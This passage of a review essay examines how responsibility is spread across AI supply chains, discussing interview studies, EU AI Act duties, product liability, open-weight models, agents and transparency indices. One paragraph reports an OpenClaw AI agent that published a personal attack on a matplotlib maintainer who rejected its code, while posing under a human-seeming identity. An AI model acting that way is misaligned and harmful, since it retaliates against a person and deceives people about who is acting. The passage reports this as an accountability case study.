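In a separate stakeholder analysis, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) ask what can be done about a harm when failures are so hard to isolate. They distinguish stopping the harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it. At the power plant, the staff could switch off the detector, but they would probably need the integrator or the maintainers to retrain it. Neither step would compensate the child's family. Hopkins, Klyman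 and colleagues argue that the available responses depend on how much power each party has and how the market is organised. Their analysis is a useful corrective to Widder and Nafus's remedies, which mostly concern prevention.

### How researchers now use the study

Later researchers often cite Widder and Nafus for the general point that supply chains spread responsibility thinly. A recent example is *No One to Blame*, in which Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) describe conditions under which they think nobody can be held accountable for an AI system, however hard people try. They drew these conditions from 15 papers and 27 interviews with technical, legal and sociotechnical experts. Widder and Nafus also conducted 27 interviews, but the two sets are separate.

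Nguyen and colleagues cite Widder and Nafus's study for three claims: that responsibility becomes diluted within organisations, that it becomes diluted between them, and that commercial incentives make accountability a lower priority. The study's interviews support the first two well as descriptions of how engineers see their work, but support the third less well. Some participants described employers who put growth first, but Widder and Nafus set out to explain the role of modularity and did not compare companies under different commercial pressures.

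The framework's main claim is also more pessimistic than anything in the original study. Widder and Nafus thought better working relationships could help. Nguyen and colleagues partly agree, saying that a company can deal with dilution internally by allocating responsibility clearly. They make their strongest claim of impossibility only about holding an AI system itself accountable, since it cannot experience punishment or remorse.

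Nguyen and colleagues turned the framework into 20 questions, each checking for one condition, and applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks with little supervision. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. It operated under a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. Nguyen and colleagues found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case. Some of the questions, such as whether the system has the characteristics of a natural person, would get the same answer for any AI system today, which makes the total less striking than it looks.

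One of the three conditions they did not detect was the pressure to put profit first, since OpenClaw is an open-source project. They still found responsibility spread among its developers, model providers, plugin authors and users. This fits Widder and Nafus's view that profit alone does not explain the pattern, though a single case assessed from three public sources is weak evidence.

These responses extend the argument, dispute its terms or test related technical claims, but none repeats the original interviews with a new group of engineers. The finding about how developers divide up responsibility therefore still rests largely on Widder and Nafus's interviews with 27 people and on Widder's later work.

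## Foundation models and the allocation of duties, 2023 to 2026

Within months of the preprint, Widder was applying its argument to policy. By then, attention had turned to foundation models, which one company trains for many uses and others build into their products. In early 2023, *Time* magazine reported that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour filtering traumatic content for ChatGPT, which runs on such a model. OpenAI replied, in part, that it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor, which managed the workers' pay and mental health concerns.

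In *Thinking Upstream*, Widder and Wong (2023) compare this reply with Nike's in the early 1990s, when photographs showed children sewing its shoes. Nike disavowed the conditions in its suppliers' factories until public pressure led it to take responsibility. Widder and Wong cite the interviews with engineers but extend the argument to a company's public defence of its own suppliers, which the interviews did not examine.

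Widder and Wong propose several ways for governments and customers to act upstream, of which trade law is the toughest. The United States bans imports of goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang unless companies can prove that no Uyghur forced labour went into them, so a company gains nothing by not knowing its suppliers. Widder and Wong also say that the UK's modern slavery law requires companies to prevent forced labour. This overstates the law, which requires large companies to publish an annual statement of the steps they have taken and allows them to state that they have taken none.

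Their other proposals include mandatory disclosure to investors, software licences with ethical conditions, and government purchasing. Purchasing looks the most promising, because legislators can require public agencies to ask how suppliers treat their data workers.

Johnston's *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) follows up the human rights proposal by reviewing more than a dozen enacted and pending laws that require companies to look for abuses among their suppliers. Some of these laws apply to AI companies, and Johnston thinks those companies are not complying. But many of the laws concern physical goods rather than services such as data labelling.

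Johnston cites Widder and Wong, and also cites Widder and Nafus to support a claim that AI companies appear to regard upstream harms as outside their responsibility. Widder and Nafus's interviews are weak evidence for that claim, because they concern individual engineers, some of whom worried a great deal about their suppliers.

### Control and the accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues do not cite Widder and Nafus, and they begin with companies' power over one another instead of engineers' beliefs. They describe the companies in an AI supply chain as interdependent, because each does something that others need, often without knowing who all the others are. The dependence is usually unequal. A small developer may rely on Amazon or Microsoft for a function its product can't work without, while the cloud company would lose little if that developer left. Problems also spread along the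 chain, so if a face recognition service performs badly on some groups of people, so will every application that uses it.

The accountability horizon is the point in a supply chain beyond which a company cannot see the others involved. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with. Cobbe and colleagues mention exam-monitoring software that repackages Amazon's face recognition for universities. Amazon would know the software company and might know the universities, but it would probably not know about a student the software wrongly flagged.

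Risk assessment is difficult when one party builds a model and another uses it, because a good assessment requires knowing both how the model was built and where it is being used, and often nobody knows both. Even an engineer who accepts responsibility may therefore be unable to do much about the risks. The interviews with engineers only partly show this.

However, how far providers can see along the supply chain is partly their choice. Cobbe and colleagues found that AI service providers typically did little or no checking of who their customers were or what they intended. They suggest that providers could identify customers as banks do and monitor for misuse, although this would let them see only a step or two further along the chain.

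Providers also keep a good deal of control after a customer has built on their service. Their contracts let them change or withdraw the service at will, while disclaiming legal responsibility for what customers do with it. Under European data protection law, they tend to describe themselves as processors, who follow a customer's instructions, even when they use the customer's data to improve their own models. That use probably makes them controllers, who have much heavier duties. The EU's Court of Justice decides who is a controller based on the facts rather than the contract, but only after someone sues or investigates.

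These companies assign responsibility to others as a legal strategy, whereas the engineers interviewed mostly believed it lay elsewhere. Improving standard contracts and persuading engineers that considering harm and checking for bias are part of their job are therefore separate tasks, and doing one will not accomplish the other.

It is also unclear how far the interviews in *Dislocated accountabilities* apply to foundation models. Many companies rent out access to a model through an API, the connection between a customer's software and the provider's computers. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute paper for UK policymakers, quotes Widder and Nafus's findings and compares ways of supplying AI. Brown observes that an API gives the developer a high level of control, including technical restrictions on prohibited uses. A developer who hands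 over code or a model knows less about what happens next and has less control over it.

A company that serves its model through an API can close the account of a customer who misuses it, so comparing its work to making pipe-making equipment is a much weaker excuse. Ignorance is still a partial excuse, because a provider that received images from the power plant's fence would not know whether the guards responded to alarms.

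Engineers could still believe that checking is someone else's job, since the translation engineer believed this even about demos he controlled. This remains a guess without new interviews at companies that run large models as a service.

### How the law answers mutual disclaimers

A review of Cobbe and colleagues' paper in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, accepts that it may be impossible to identify which company caused a particular output, but points out that the law has dealt with similar problems before. Under joint and several liability, for example, an injured person can recover the full amount from any one of several responsible parties, who then settle the shares among themselves. The review also warns that rules aimed at the largest AI companies could help them by making it harder for competitors to enter the market.

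The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or model and places it on the market, and a deployer uses a system under its own authority. Most of the heaviest duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, fall on providers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools and some safety components in electricity supply.

Under Article 25, a downstream company becomes the provider, and takes over the provider's duties, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes that system high-risk. Suppose the power plant's integrator had bought a system for counting shoppers and adapted it to guard the fence. The integrator would become the provider if the new use counted as high-risk.

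The original vendor must still cooperate by supplying information and reasonable technical access, unless it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its documentation. Component suppliers must also agree in writing to give the provider the help it needs. People who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. The maintainers of the person detector would therefore probably have no duty to help the integrator under this rule.

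Cobbe and colleagues had criticised the 2021 draft of the Act for giving a downstream company duties it could not meet while leaving the original developer with none. The final text partly corrects this, though the integrator still carries the main burden for a model it did not train. Article 25 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

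Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of general-purpose AI models, the Act's term for foundation models, to give information to companies that build the models into their own systems. This information must explain what a model can and cannot do and help those companies meet their own legal duties. It includes the model's intended tasks, its acceptable uses, and the type and origin of its training data.

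The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, and providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers of open-source models do not owe this documentation unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The documentation is close to the model card that Widder and Nafus wanted companies to pass along, but Article 53 does not require similar information to flow back to the model's developer.

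The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation and treats software, including AI, as a product. It makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product if the component made that product defective and the finished product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. When several companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim full compensation from any of them, and a contract between the companies cannot remove that right. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

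This would help the child's family more than anything in the AI Act, because they could claim from the integrator without working out whether the model or the installation was mostly to blame. They would still have to show that the product was defective, although the directive lets courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some difficult cases, presume a defect. The library's maintainers would not be liable for a fault in their model if they had released it free of charge outside any commercial activity, but the integrator would be.

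Neither EU law cites Widder and Nafus, and both build on older European rules about product safety and defective goods.

In the United States, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether an upstream supplier could be liable. Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had supplied a component of the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge held that Google could be liable as a component manufacturer if, as Garcia alleged, it had substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

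A judge assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not find that Google had done this. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no court decided the question. The test is awkward for anyone who wants developers to work more closely together, because a supplier that helps a customer integrate its model takes on more legal risk than one that does not. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress as of early December 2026, would instead make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to the news outlet Transformer.

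### The dispute over open weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, modify them and run the model on their own computers. In *Responsibility follows control*, a blog post on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal, argues that responsibility for such a model should be divided according to what each party controls. The developer controls testing and release. The website that hosts the files controls security checks and information about where the model came from. A company that builds a product with the model controls what data and tools it can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

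Buytaert compares this to road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers need a licence, and in many US states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. He would let a government block the release of a model only if there were clear evidence that releasing it would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, though he thought one eventually would.

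On the opposing view, release is the decisive act. Drawing on earlier research into deepfake software, Widder and Wong argue that the harm in such cases comes from distributing a system freely, and so widely, rather than from its design. Buytaert acknowledges the strongest argument for restricting release, which is that the developer can't withdraw every copy, monitor how people use the system or keep the safeguards in place. His comparison with cars is weakest here, because a manufacturer can recall a dangerous car.

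Buytaert's own principle implies that the decision to release a model carries great responsibility, because it is the last thing the developer controls. There is a harder disagreement about how much it matters that similar models are already available. Their availability gives a government good reason not to block a release that would change little, but it is a poor excuse for the developer after an injury, at least if Kiener is right about the unused backup. The EU has taken a middle course by exempting open-source developers from some duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

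### Agents and the limits of user responsibility

AI agents make it harder for the downstream company to answer for the result. A user gives an agent a goal, and the agent chooses the steps, uses software tools and may recruit other agents. Reed, Austria and colleagues argue in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that most regulation still puts the whole risk of failure on the user, by which they mean an organisation such as a bank. They cite Cobbe and colleagues but not Widder and Nafus.

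Regulators have had good reasons for holding users responsible. When the Dutch tax authority's scoring system wrongly marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters, the authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection regulator rejected this argument because the authority had chosen to deploy the system and act on its results.

Reed and colleagues do not want to excuse such users, but they object that a user may not know about a risk that someone else created. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential or be unaware of the problem. The risk may also arise only when several suppliers' technologies interact, even though each supplier chose reasonably. A bank can ask for information in its contract only if it knows what to ask for.

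They also identify a perverse incentive to monitor less. A company that monitors its agent closely produces evidence that it knew about a problem, perhaps too late to prevent the harm but early enough to make it liable, while a company that monitors very little can more plausibly plead ignorance. This resembles the virtual reality lead's relief at not having to meet users, except that here the law could reward companies for knowing less.

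Reed and colleagues would keep the user as the main responsible party but bring suppliers into the regulatory system. Financial regulators already do some of this. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority requires firms that outsource important services to secure access to information from their suppliers, which has led suppliers to offer special terms to financial firms. Since 2025 the UK Treasury has also been able to bring a supplier under direct supervision by designating it as critical to the financial system.

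The proposal is sensible, though it comes from a project that receives funding from Microsoft, a major supplier of AI services. It may also understate what users can control. As Buytaert points out, the people who configure an agent decide whether it can delete a file or make a payment without approval. A bank, for example, can refuse an agent access to customers' accounts even if it cannot predict the agent's choices.

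### What outsiders can see

Regulators and injured people need information about the supply chain before they can use any of these rules. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of public disclosure. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about the two ends of the chain, with their training data and computing power at one end and how people used the models and what effects the models had at the other.

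The average fell partly because Wan and colleagues revised the index's criteria and added companies. But some companies also became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The index also does not measure compliance with Article 53, because most of the information that law requires goes to regulators and customers instead of the public.

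Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, tried to document the links between organisations. They started with 36 foundation model developers, searched Google month by month for news of their deals, and used a language model to extract relationships from the results. From more than 13,000 public documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026, they identified about 9,700 organisations. The researchers checked 50 randomly chosen relationships by hand and confirmed every detail they examined in 45. Of the other five, one had a wrong status and four had sources they could not check.

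The map can show outsiders links beyond those a single company can see. For example, it records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, used OpenAI's models through a Microsoft licence. It also suggests that a few companies dominate. Cen and colleagues measured concentration in links that involve AI models by squaring each company's share of the links and adding up the squares. The total was 0.036, the same as if about 28 companies had equal shares, although 1,204 companies appeared in that part of the map. This figure should be interpreted cautiously because it counts reported relationships, not sales, and because the search began with the same large developers that the map shows to be central.

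Cen and colleagues cite Widder and Nafus for the idea that people may take responsibility only for components under their direct control.

The map leaves out private deals, relies mainly on English-language sources, and has poor coverage of small firms far from the large developers. The power plant's integrator would probably not appear on it. The map also records organisations rather than individuals, so it can show that a data-labelling company worked for OpenAI, but not what either company knew about the people who did the labelling.
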